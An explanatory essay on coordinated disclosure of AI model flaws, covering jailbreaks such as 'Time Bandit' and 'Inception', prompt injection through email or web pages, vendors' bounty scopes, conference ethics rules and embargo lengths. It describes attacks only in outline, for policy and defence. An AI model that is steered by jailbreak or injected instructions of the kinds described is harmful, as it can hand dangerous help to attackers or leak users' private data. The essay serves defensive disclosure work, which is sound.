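# Telling AI providers about model vulnerabilities before publication, and whether 90 days suits architectural flaws

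## What a model vulnerability is and how disclosure works

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling other people about a security weakness in a computer system, usually first the company that can fix it and later everyone else. The practice began with ordinary software and now extends to AI models, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Someone who discovers a weakness in a model (the finder) can tell the company that develops or serves it (the provider), publish the finding, do both in either order, or do nothing. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since 1988. Its *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes doing nothing as a perfectly reasonable choice in many situations. The finder may be busy, or the product may no longer be supported.

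CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The cause can be a design decision or an unexpected interaction between systems as well as a programming error, so the term can cover models. AI researchers often prefer the broader term "flaw". *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design, which includes bias and other failures that need no attacker.

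A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its safeguards should block. An attacker can use one to obtain what CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) calls "illicit or dangerous content".

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material a model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows that text as an instruction. The victim can be an ordinary user. *HackedGPT*, by the security company Tenable, describes weaknesses in ChatGPT that could expose private information from a person's chat history.

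Training-data extraction means getting a model to output passages from its training data. According to Cattell and colleagues, when the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it offered as evidence articles that ChatGPT had reproduced word for word.

### Silence, full disclosure and coordination

The oldest argument in the field is over who should hear about a vulnerability, and when. Under non-disclosure, only a small group ever learns of it. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, vendors (the software industry's term for providers) favor this approach to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, while some finders hope that attackers won't discover an unpublished vulnerability. It is hard to know whether that hope is justified, because the cases that would settle the question are hidden by definition.

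Under the opposite policy, immediate full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, typically including working code that demonstrates the attack. The vendor learns of it at the same time or shortly before. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* puts the usual advance notice at less than a day. Defenders argue that users can protect themselves only against problems they know about, that publicity forces vendors to act, and that other researchers need the details to confirm the finding.

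Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) sits between the two. The finder tells the provider privately, allows time for a response, and then publishes. CERT/CC avoids "responsible disclosure", an older name for something similar, because vendors call it irresponsible to publish without a patch, while finders call it irresponsible to take so long to produce one.

CVD sets the order of events but not how much the finder eventually publishes. CERT/CC says coordinated cases typically end in limited disclosure, which gives users enough information to protect themselves but withholds the attack code or other technical details.

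Machine-learning researchers developed different disclosure habits from those in software security. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020) found that they worked under what might be called a "zero notification paradigm", in which they published attacks without first warning the people who developed or used the algorithm. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, who worked at CERT/CC and its parent institute, thought this would almost certainly clash with the customs of software security, but declined to predict which side would give way.

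### From report to publication

CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes the ideal case, in which a finder deals directly with one vendor. The finder sends a report, and the vendor's staff check it and quickly acknowledge it. They then tell the finder about the planned patch and when they expect to release it, and the finder agrees to publish on the same day. The response window is the time between private notice and the finder's publication date, and for years it has usually been 90 days. The embargo is the agreement to keep the details secret during that window.

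While the vendor works on the patch, the finder may test it and report the results. Towards the end, each side drafts an advisory (a public notice that explains the problem and how to get the patch) and comments on the other's draft. The vendor may first release the patch privately to companies that depend on its product. Both sides publish their advisories on the agreed day. Soon afterwards, the vulnerability gets a public entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each listed vulnerability a unique number. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds a severity score.

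A coordinator such as CERT/CC can join the process, agree on the embargo with both sides and pass the report to other affected companies. When CERT/CC coordinates, it typically shares its draft one to two weeks before publication.

CERT/CC calls the direct version of disclosure "very idealized". Vendors sometimes stop answering, and many finders then publish alone. CERT/CC accepts this but recommends sending the vendor a draft first. Evidence that attackers are already using the vulnerability is a strong reason to publish earlier than planned. CERT/CC also advises that once coordination has plainly failed, it may make more sense to publish early than to keep withholding information that people could use to defend their systems.

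### Fix and mitigation

Nearly every step in that sequence relies on a patch being on its way. Spring and colleagues define a fix as either a patch that removes the vulnerable code or the retirement of the vulnerable system. A mitigation leaves the vulnerable code in place but reduces the impact, for instance by filtering inputs to make an attack harder. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* makes the same distinction and says that a full fix is preferable in nearly all cases, while mitigation advice is at best temporary.

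Coverage of jailbreaks tends to blur the difference between a fix and a mitigation. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reported that many ChatGPT jailbreaks had been patched over the years while researchers kept finding new ways around the guardrails. Strictly speaking, a change that blocks one jailbreak but leaves the model open to close variants is a mitigation, even if it is announced as a patch. Conventional software has a milder version of this problem. A report often describes only one of several paths to the vulnerable code, and CERT/CC tells developers to look for the others before they settle on a repair. But those paths all lead to the same code, and correcting it closes every one of them.

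### Where a flaw can sit

Spring and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a vulnerability can occur, from the most specific to the most abstract.

A configuration vulnerability is in one deployed copy of a product. The software is sound, but an administrator has set it up insecurely, for example by leaving a system directory open for anyone to alter. An implementation vulnerability is in the code the vendor distributes, and most vulnerabilities people discuss are of this kind. Machine-learning software has them too. Spring and colleagues cite a buffer overflow, a common memory-handling mistake, in the TensorFlow library, and existing procedures handle it easily.

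A protocol vulnerability is a flaw in an agreed way for devices to exchange information, such as Bluetooth. Every product that follows the protocol has the flaw, however carefully it was programmed, and the repair has to start with whoever designed the protocol. An algorithm vulnerability is a flaw in a mathematical procedure, and every protocol and product that relies on the procedure inherits it. Historically the term applied to cryptography. The last case that Spring and colleagues could cite was probably the practical attack in 2008 on MD5, a method of fingerprinting data. Vulnerability specialists therefore had very little recent practice with algorithm vulnerabilities when machine learning made that practice necessary.

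A flaw in a machine learning system may be in the learning algorithm or in one particular trained model. A developer runs the algorithm over data to produce the model, which consists largely of numbers called weights.

Spring and colleagues use CERT/CC's note VU#425163 as their example of a vulnerability in the algorithm. The note covers gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their weights step by step to reduce error. Attackers can make classifiers trained this way, which sort inputs into categories, give arbitrary wrong answers. As their example for the trained model, Spring and colleagues use a T-shirt whose printed pattern prevents two published object detectors from detecting the person wearing it.

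An operator could counter the T-shirt by switching to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is much harder to make than a printed one. For VU#425163, however, there is only general advice about protecting whatever surrounds the model, and the one known fix "basically boils down to defense-in-depth".

Under the rules for assigning CVE numbers, if a specification can be implemented securely, each product that fails to do so gets its own number. If no secure way exists, one number covers all the products. Floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions, has known errors, but programmers know how to work with it safely, so a vulnerability there is the fault of the particular product. No one knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so Spring and colleagues concluded that VU#425163 should get a single number under the rules. But several of them and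 their CERT/CC colleagues preferred to file it as a general category of weakness, partly because nobody owns gradient descent and so it has no vendor to hold responsible.

A model-specific vulnerability is a weakness shown in a named model or product. An architectural flaw is a weakness that follows from the design or training of a whole kind of system, so removing it requires a redesign. Spring and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT existed and took their main examples from classifiers and object detectors, so applying their scheme to language models takes some judgement.

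"Time Bandit", the jailbreak in CERT/CC's ChatGPT-4o note, is a fair example of a model-specific vulnerability. The researcher Dave Kuszmar found that setting a conversation in a particular historical period could bypass the safeguards, and the note concerns one provider's product. VU#425163 describes an architectural flaw. Prompt injection looks architectural too, because a language model takes in its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text.

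A case from three months after Time Bandit is harder to classify. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method called "Inception", which uses imaginary scenarios to get past safeguards, and CERT/CC's data for the note list Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek among the affected services. Inception is a transferable flaw, meaning that it works on models from more than one provider. The cause probably lies in something the models have in common, since Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek seem unlikely to have each made the same isolated mistake. Yet each company could presumably train its own model to recognise this trick, without redesigning anything or waiting for the other two. Transferability alone therefore doesn't show which kind of flaw Inception is. If such training were enough to stop the whole family of similar tricks, Inception would be a model-specific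 vulnerability that happened to occur in several models, but if new variants kept working for the same reason, it would be a symptom of an architectural flaw.

### Hosted models and released weights

A patch for installed software protects people only after whoever runs the software installs it. Cattell and colleagues point out that most consumer models instead run on the provider's machines, and users reach them through a website or an API (a connection for other programs). In CERT/CC's terms, the provider of a hosted model is both the vendor and the deployer. It can therefore change the model for every user at once, without the wait for installation that is the slowest part of many software repairs.

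Other parts of disclosure are harder with models. A model's behaviour is probabilistic, so an attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and a single bad output proves little. Cattell and colleagues compare a model to a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. A report of one missed message is of little use to the company that runs the filter, but a report of an easy, repeatable way to get messages past it is valuable. Someone who reports a jailbreak likewise has to show how reliably it works, as well as that it worked once.

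There may also be no faulty line of code to correct. Spring and colleagues observed that researchers could not isolate the root cause of a weakness in a model well enough to know which lines, or which algorithm, to change. A repair can mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or narrowing its purpose. For example, the public record attributes Apple's fix for a vulnerability in Face ID, its facial-recognition lock, to "improving Face ID machine learning models", and as of 2020 Apple had released no further details.

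Model versions also complicate disclosure. Users of a hosted model often cannot see which version they have, and after a repair they can no longer reproduce the problem as evidence. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), for *FLARE-AI*, a study of systems for reporting AI flaws, that a report naming only the model is too vague to act on. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, exists in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, an API or other companies' products, such as the programming tool Cursor, so the developer needs to know which combination failed.

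A provider controls a model it hosts, but loses that control when it releases the weights. Copies then sit on machines the provider cannot reach, other people build modified versions, and no one can recall any of them. When Spring and colleagues wrote about the detectors that the T-shirt defeats, one had been available since 2016 and the other had spread into multiple implementations that would be hard even to list. The provider can publish a corrected model, but anyone, including an attacker, can keep using the old one. Spring and colleagues count OpenAI's release of GPT-2, an early language model, as an attempt at coordinated disclosure because the company staged it over six months. In that case, OpenAI waited before releasing the full model, while it could still change its mind.

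## Why the provider should be told first

A jailbreak is usually a piece of text, or a procedure that takes a paragraph to describe. Once a finder publishes one that works, anyone can try it within minutes, including people with no technical skill. A closed model runs only on machines the provider controls, so users and other researchers cannot repair it. Until the provider acts, publication mostly helps attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that a powerful jailbreak is not safe to post openly because malicious users could collect dangerous information from the affected models before anyone blocks the method. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release.

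With advance notice, the provider's staff can run the attack and see which versions of the model it affects. They can also search their logs for earlier conversations that used the same method, which may reveal that someone has been abusing it for months. This search is easier before publication, because afterwards the logs fill up with attempts by curious readers. The staff can also block the attack with a filter or further training, and warn business customers whose products depend on the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe that companies can usually implement a fix once they know about a jailbreak, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Most of these changes are mitigations rather than complete fixes, but having one ready on publication day still protects people when interest in the method is probably highest.

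The computing association USENIX takes the argument further in the ethics guidelines for its 2026 security symposium. An attacker may independently find the same vulnerability (rediscovery), so a finder who tells nobody also leaves people exposed, and repairs take time. USENIX therefore expects researchers to notify the responsible party as soon as they discover a vulnerability, or to explain why a delay is in the interest of users or the public. This is stricter than CERT/CC's view that doing nothing is often reasonable, but CERT/CC's advice is for anyone who happens upon a bug, including people who weren't looking for one and don't plan to publish, as the academics USENIX addresses do.

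Telling the provider first can also protect the finder. Cattell and colleagues note that coordinated disclosure shows good faith and helps researchers avoid legal conflict. This protection is less certain for people who test AI models. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, probing a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies, and a safe harbour (a promise not to take legal action or close accounts over good-faith research) may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Governments have encouraged such promises. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported that in July 2026 agencies from the US, the UK, the Netherlands and Japan jointly published guidance for vendors on running a disclosure programme, including safe-harbour wording.

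### Where the argument weakens

Once a provider has released a model's weights, only the operators who run copies of the model can change those copies. Operators can add a filter or switch to another model once they learn about the problem, but nobody has a full list of them, so many will learn about it only from a public announcement. Private notice therefore achieves less than it does for a closed model.

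Private notice to the provider of an open model is still worth giving, because the provider may know its larger customers, and hosting services that run the model for other companies can act on the warning. The finder should also check whether the attack works on closed models. As Spring and colleagues explain, an attack is easier to develop on a model whose internals the attacker can inspect. If the attack also works on closed models, their providers have the most use for the notice, since they can still change what their users receive.

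If the method is already public, publishing it again gives attackers nothing new, so waiting protects very little. For example, Spring and colleagues noted that researchers had known about the weakness in gradient descent for years, which made it hard to say who should be told privately. The provider may not have seen the public account, though, so a short message takes little effort and may help.

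A method can also be only partly public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide variety of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. All of them combined simple techniques that were already publicly available, but attackers could have used the new information about which combinations worked on which models. A finder with a result like that has good reason to treat it as unpublished.

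If a provider doesn't answer, the finder can't assume that reporting a vulnerability will lead to a fix. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in October 2025, he received only an automated reply. The report was still worth sending, but secrecy protects people only if someone is working on the problem or if no attacker has found the method. The provider may be working on a fix without replying, so the finder should test the method again before deciding what to publish. A coordinator may also get an answer where an individual could not. If nothing changes, the case for a public warning becomes strong. Publishing the working prompt needs a separate justification, because a prompt that produces instructions for a chemical weapon is just as dangerous whether or not the provider replies.

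### Model providers and application builders

Many people use a model through a product that another company has built on it, such as a customer-service assistant or a programming tool. The model's provider can retrain the model, filter what passes through its API, and suspend abusive accounts. The company that built the product writes the standing instructions sent with every request, chooses what the model reads, decides what it may do without a person's approval, and can often switch to a different model.

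Suppose a malicious email causes an AI assistant to forward someone's private messages to a stranger. The model provider can train the model to resist such instructions, but this may not work. The company that built the assistant can require the user to confirm before it sends anything, which gives the user a chance to stop the theft even if the model obeys the email. Because each company can do something the other cannot, the finder should tell both, though it is less clear whether every new prompt injection deserves a private report. If the finder can query the model directly, they can test whether the attack works without the product around it. If it does, the main report should go to the model provider. If it works only inside the product, the builder's instructions or tools are probably involved, and the builder should hear first.

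Repairs outside the model are not new. Spring and colleagues describe how an operator with a vulnerable image-recognition model can filter images before they reach it, or change the software that acts on its answers so that a wrong answer does less damage. Cattell and colleagues mention a vulnerability in Proofpoint's email security system, the first caused by a machine-learning model to receive a CVE number. An attacker with enough examples and the scores the system gave them could build a copy of the model to practise on. The mitigation was to limit the information the system revealed.

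Finders often can't tell which model a product contains. Longpre and Appel observe in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that companies put general-purpose models into prominent products, often without the public knowing in advance, so it is difficult to list everyone who might need a report. A practical solution is to tell the product's builder, which knows its model supplier, and ask it to pass the report on.

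A transferable flaw is difficult to disclose because it can affect many providers. Longpre and Appel say that many researchers who find a flaw either report it to nobody or tell only one developer, overlooking the other affected companies. Telling only one can leave the others worse off, because attackers can learn from its announcement what to try elsewhere. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to those who can act on it, including data providers, model developers, app developers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the centre would also set the waiting period before public disclosure and help handle requests for more time.

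### What a report should contain

Longpre and Appel have designed a standard AI flaw report based partly on the forms used in software security. The finder identifies the system, states when the problem occurred, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies it violates, and adds tags that help the provider prioritize. For flaws in the model's output, the report should also state how often the relevant prompts produce the undesirable output.

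The times matter more here than in a report about installed software, because the provider can use them to identify from its records which version of a hosted model answered. They also help staff find the conversation in the logs and distinguish it from real abuse.

The provider is most likely to dispute how often the failure occurs. Cattell and colleagues warn that a vendor may reject a valid report by asserting that the system is operating within its normal parameters, a statistical claim that nobody outside can verify. A finder who writes only "the model gave a prohibited answer" invites that response. A report that the same method succeeded in 17 of 20 fresh conversations, with all 20 attached, is harder to dismiss. It also helps to name the policy the answer violated, because the provider has already written down what its model should refuse, while an argument about whether an answer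 was harmful in general can go on for a long time.

The finder does not have to explain why the attack works, since the provider has better access to look for the cause. The report can also leave out some dangerous details of the output. Barton-Cooper sent redacted evidence with his report to SpaceXAI. Redaction is sensible when the output concerns weapons, since staff who have the prompt can produce the full answer themselves. It also helps to list any other models the attack works on, any other companies that already know, and the planned publication date.

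### The habit of publishing without warning

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them, did not traditionally report vulnerabilities to providers. Spring and colleagues described this as a "zero notification paradigm", and it covered a large body of work. By 2020, a widely followed list of papers in the field had more than 1,900 entries from 2014 onwards.

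The habit had understandable causes. There was no list of which products used which algorithms or trained models, so an author often had no obvious person to warn. Academics were also under heavy pressure to share results quickly and widely. Much of the field studied attackers who could make only small, mathematically bounded changes to an input. Spring and colleagues explain that researchers chose this restriction because it made the analysis tractable, and that real attackers were unlikely to keep to it. An author probably didn't think of a theorem or experiment about such an attacker as a report about somebody's product.

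Spring and colleagues expected the clash to come through the CVE system. In the case they imagined, researchers post a flaw in a machine-learning algorithm online, and overnight a widely used product has a CVE number against it. Many organisations' policies require them to repair listed vulnerabilities promptly, and US federal civilian agencies generally take an instruction to patch all "known" vulnerabilities to mean the listed ones. Their administrators would have to deal with a flaw that the vendor had only just heard about and that perhaps nobody knew how to fix. Spring and colleagues were unsure whether academics would agree to hold back their attacks to prevent this.

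### What security conferences now require

Most leading security conferences expect authors to notify the provider before publishing a vulnerability. USENIX listed jailbreaks and prompt injection among the attacks that papers for its 2026 symposium might study, so its disclosure rule applied to work on language models. Authors risked rejection if they had not notified the responsible party before submitting and gave no convincing ethical argument for the delay. They also had to state whom they had told and what came of it. For widespread vulnerabilities, USENIX suggested going through a coordinator such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

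In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one, and it recommends consulting the 2026 guidelines. Reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

IEEE S&P, the other long-established symposium in the field, sets a firm deadline for notifying vendors. Its call for 2027 strongly recommends that authors do so before they submit. Those who have not must explain why, describe their plan, and notify vendors by the deadline for replying to reviewers. The chairs will consider a longer delay only in exceptional situations. The rule leaves a gap because authors may post a preprint while their paper is under review. Someone could publish an attack online in the first week, tell the vendor months later, and still meet the deadline. Under the same call, researchers are expected to avoid "gratuitous harm" to users, which should rule this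 out in serious cases.

NDSS, a symposium on network and system security, asks less of authors. Those who report a potentially high-impact vulnerability in 2027 should describe their disclosure or at least discuss their plan for it. ACM CCS requires an ethics section in any 2026 paper that analyses real-world vulnerabilities. It gives responsible disclosure as an example of a step that reduces harm, and otherwise follows the USENIX policy for 2026.

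None of those four conferences gives a standard number of days, but ACNS, a smaller conference on applied cryptography and network security, does. Its 2026 *Call for Papers*, which adapts the rules of IEEE S&P, treats a window of 45 to 90 days before publication as consistent with authors' ethical obligations.

Elsewhere the length of the window depends largely on the review calendar. For example, an author who told a provider about a flaw on 25 August 2026, the first submission deadline for USENIX's 2027 symposium, would give it at least 142 days before the paper appeared in the proceedings, because final versions are due on 14 January. If the author asked for an embargo until the symposium opens on 11 August 2027, the provider would have 351 days. But USENIX lets authors post preprints or disclose a vulnerability publicly during review, so the provider isn't guaranteed either period. All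 of these rules also affect only authors who want a place at the conference, so they don't constrain someone who posts a jailbreak on social media.

The conference rules contain a second conflict, between disclosure and open science. USENIX expects authors to share the code and data behind their results so that others can check them. For an attack paper, this can mean releasing the attack. In 2026 USENIX allowed authors to withhold material, with an explanation, to prevent its hostile use before defences were in place. The 2027 call keeps an exception for adversarial risk.

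### Objections to private notice

Most complaints about private notice concern what happens after the provider has the report. The most common is that a provider can thank the finder, do nothing, and rely on a non-disclosure agreement to keep the finding quiet. This does happen, but the provider's power comes from the agreement, so a finder who sends an email and signs nothing can still publish.

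Private notice can also protect a provider's reputation by keeping the public uninformed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. If the provider quietly repairs the model, customers and policymakers may never learn how weak it was. Later publication corrects this only if people believe it, and the repair may have made the attack impossible to reproduce. A finder should therefore collect complete, dated evidence before sending the report, so that the provider doesn't control the evidence as well as the repair. The finder can also ask a colleague or a coordinator to confirm the result while the attack still works.

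The most serious objection to telling the provider first is that it delays public warnings, and the force of this objection depends on who is in danger. If a jailbreak helps someone plan an attack, the potential victims are strangers who could do little with a warning. But if a prompt injection exposes private messages, users could protect themselves by disconnecting their email or deleting their chat history. They keep taking the risk during the embargo only because nobody has told them about it. Part of the answer is to publish a warning without the method. "Do not connect this assistant to your email until further notice" gives an attacker a hint, but much less than a working example would.

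Notifying the provider takes researchers little time, though they may also object that it slows down their work. Sending a report takes an afternoon, and a conference paper spends months in review anyway. The delay comes from promising to wait before publishing.

The argument for telling a provider first justifies only a limited promise to delay publication. The finder should notify the provider promptly and withhold the method while a repair is under way, but need not let the provider decide whether the public ever hears about the vulnerability. A provider with that power could delay publication for as long as it would be embarrassing. USENIX and IEEE S&P require authors to inform vendors, but neither requires the vendor's approval for publication. ACNS notes that long windows may keep vulnerabilities from the public for extended periods.

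Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to return to the older custom in software security, in which a finder accepted an embargo of a few months and could still inform other affected parties privately. They would let a provider restrict the release of full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or the agreed period has ended. They praise Anthropic's disclosure programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model, which lets researchers publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company. This requirement can still allow the company to block publication if the two sides disagree about the date. A finder can reduce that risk by naming a publication date in the first message and postponing it only if the provider asks and the finder agrees.

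## How a report reaches a provider, and what happens to it

Someone who finds a vulnerability and wants to tell the provider before publishing needs somewhere to send the report. The provider's staff then decide whether they handle that kind of problem, judge how serious it is, change something if they can, and agree with the finder on when to publish. Software companies developed this process over decades, and the larger AI companies now have much of it in place for ordinary security bugs. Jailbreak reports are more likely to stall, often because the company excludes jailbreaks from the programme that would otherwise handle them.

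### Finding an address

Companies generally take reports in one of three ways. Some run a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports. Others run a vulnerability disclosure programme, which sets rules but pays nothing. Some only publish an email address for security matters.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for these channels at 264 AI vendors. They started from product lists in nine AI-related categories from the market research firm Gartner and counted each company once. The sample includes model developers, makers of generative-AI applications and suppliers of model-training tools, but not companies that only put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they searched security.txt files (the standard file for listing a website's security contact), three bounty platforms and the web, then checked the company's own site.

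The researchers found a reporting channel at 168 of 264 vendors, or 64%. About 40% of the sample ran bounty programmes, 16% ran unpaid programmes, and another 21 companies offered little more than a contact address. They found no channel at the other 96. Some of those may have one that is hard to find, but anyone trying to report a flaw would presumably have the same trouble.

The companies without a reporting channel are mostly lesser-known ones. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data-science and machine-learning platforms. Someone who finds a jailbreak for a leading model can therefore nearly always find where to report it, while someone who finds a flaw in a less prominent AI product may have only a general contact, such as the sales department.

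### What counts as in scope

Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text from those policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check the method, two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and the score is adjusted for matches by chance. The team then counted how often the policies placed each type of flaw in or out of scope. The table gives the main types.

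| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (planting harmful training examples) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false output presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

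The numbers are small, since the 27% acceptance rate that Piao and colleagues give for jailbreaks means three policies out of eleven, but the pattern is fairly clear. Vendors accept an AI vulnerability when it threatens something their security staff already protect, such as customers' data or the company's intellectual property, and hesitate when the complaint is about what the model wrote. They accept prompt injection more often than jailbreaking, probably because it has an obvious victim among the company's own users.

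Eight vendors said they excluded a type of report because it had too little demonstrable impact, and seven said the behaviour was expected. Five objected that such problems could not be reproduced reliably, and four accepted the risk as low. Only two, one of them OpenAI, said they couldn't patch the problem.

Piao and colleagues sorted 264 vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors tell finders how to report at least some AI problems. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports, although they may exclude jailbreaks. Another 29 only add AI products or attack types to their existing lists, and eight, including OpenAI, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing. The 115 "silent" vendors have a reporting channel but don't mention AI vulnerabilities. Of the 103 "restrictive" vendors, 96 have no channel and seven refuse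 AI reports outright.

The label "restrictive" is a little harsh for a start-up that has never written a policy, and a policy that doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities isn't a refusal to handle them. Cursor's policy didn't mention them, yet the company patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its programming assistant. Another 49 vendors that are silent on AI vulnerabilities use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose forms include categories for AI flaws. A finder can submit a report there but can't know in advance whether the vendor will treat it as valid.

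Few vendors accept reports about the kinds of failure that reach the news most often. Piao and colleagues used a public database to examine 320 incidents involving companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation together made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The database relies heavily on press coverage, and the press is much more likely to cover an offensive chatbot than a quiet data leak, so these problems probably make up a smaller share of all failures.

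The study covers policies up to August 2025. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since opened new channels.

### Where a jailbreak goes

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its main bounty programme because it does not consider model safety issues to be discrete bugs that it can fix directly. It asks finders to use a feedback form instead, so its researchers can use the reports to improve the model. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a second public programme for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. The new programme accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent (a model that acts on the user's behalf) and cause harm or leak private data. It also excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for them on subjects such as biological weapons.

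The new programme requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time. Some threshold is reasonable, since staff can't investigate every odd output, but this one excludes attacks that would be very profitable. If an attacker emailed a thousand people an injection that worked 30% of the time, about 300 of their assistants would follow it.

The 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's bounty policy made a similar division. The programme covered infrastructure and code but not jailbreaks, though the company gave an email address for reporting them and asked for enough detail to repeat the attack. It has since opened a separate channel for one kind of jailbreak, described below.

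According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks and other problems with model content from their disclosure programmes. In the policies that Piao and colleagues examined, Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible. The first argument comes from ordinary security, where a person who breaks only their own copy of a program harms nobody else. It doesn't fit a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon, because the people in danger are outside the session.

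Google's second argument, that repairing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", is harder to dismiss. The company prefers to rely on the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They and Google may both be right, because Google could quickly block a particular method without being able to remove the underlying weakness. If so, a report is useful to Google even though it won't lead to a complete fix.

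Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement and cannot follow what happens next. A separate form is for complaints about unlawful content, and Google warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither tool has room to describe the method used to get the response. This is a serious defect for reporting jailbreaks, because staff who see only one bad answer may correct that answer and leave the technique working.

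SpaceXAI tells finders to email model issues to its safety team. Barton-Cooper followed that instruction in October 2025 when he reported the universal jailbreak, and he received only an automated reply. His screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, so it seems unlikely that anyone who opened the message thought it trivial. Perhaps nobody opened it. This one report can't show how SpaceXAI treats reports in general.

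Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to such silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting risks because the record could help plaintiffs prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this explains SpaceXAI's conduct. The incentive to stay silent is also weaker than it looks, because the finder keeps a copy of the email, and a company that ignored a warning would probably be harder to defend in court than one that answered it.

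A researcher outside the bounty programmes can report a chemical or biological jailbreak through OpenAI's form or Anthropic's email address, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go a little too far when they claim that such a researcher has nowhere to disclose one safely. But the researcher has no assurance that a suitable person will read the report and act on it. The two say they have needed personal contacts to get attention for their findings, and most researchers don't have any.

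### Replies and legal protection

OpenAI (2025) aims in its CVE policy to acknowledge ordinary security reports within three business days, and Anthropic promises the same in its bounty policy. Piao and colleagues found commitments of this sort in 65% of the policies that mention AI and 31% of those that don't. An acknowledgement confirms only that the report arrived, and neither company sets a deadline for finishing the investigation. OpenAI's CVE policy also excludes jailbreaks.

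The difference is larger for safe harbour, at 67% against 18%. OpenAI explicitly extends its safe harbour to research on model issues, even though it won't pay for the results. In a 2023 policy, the company promised to treat good-faith research as authorized under the main US anti-hacking law and to waive any of its own terms that interfered with the work.

Anthropic's protection for researchers is less certain when they report jailbreaks. The company promises not to take legal action over research that follows its bounty policy, but jailbreaks fall outside the programme, and Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith. It also doesn't promise to keep researchers' accounts open. A researcher who depends on access to Claude might worry more about losing an account than about a lawsuit.

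Both companies withhold protection from anyone who makes threats. This is a sensible rule against blackmail, but the customary deadline for a provider could be mistaken for a threat. In 2023 OpenAI refused safe harbour for reports made "under threat of full disclosure", which a nervous finder could read as covering a polite note that publication will follow in 90 days. OpenAI's later bounty rules refer to extortion, threats and similar tactics. A finder should still tell the provider the planned publication date, but as information, without attaching a request for money or anything else.

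### Disagreement about severity

Once staff accept a report, they decide how urgent it is. Software companies use common scoring systems for this, while AI developers mostly grade jailbreaks by their own unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that a finding one developer puts in its top category may hardly interest another. They report that companies dispute even FAR.AI's severity ratings and set the repair schedule themselves, despite its contacts in the industry.

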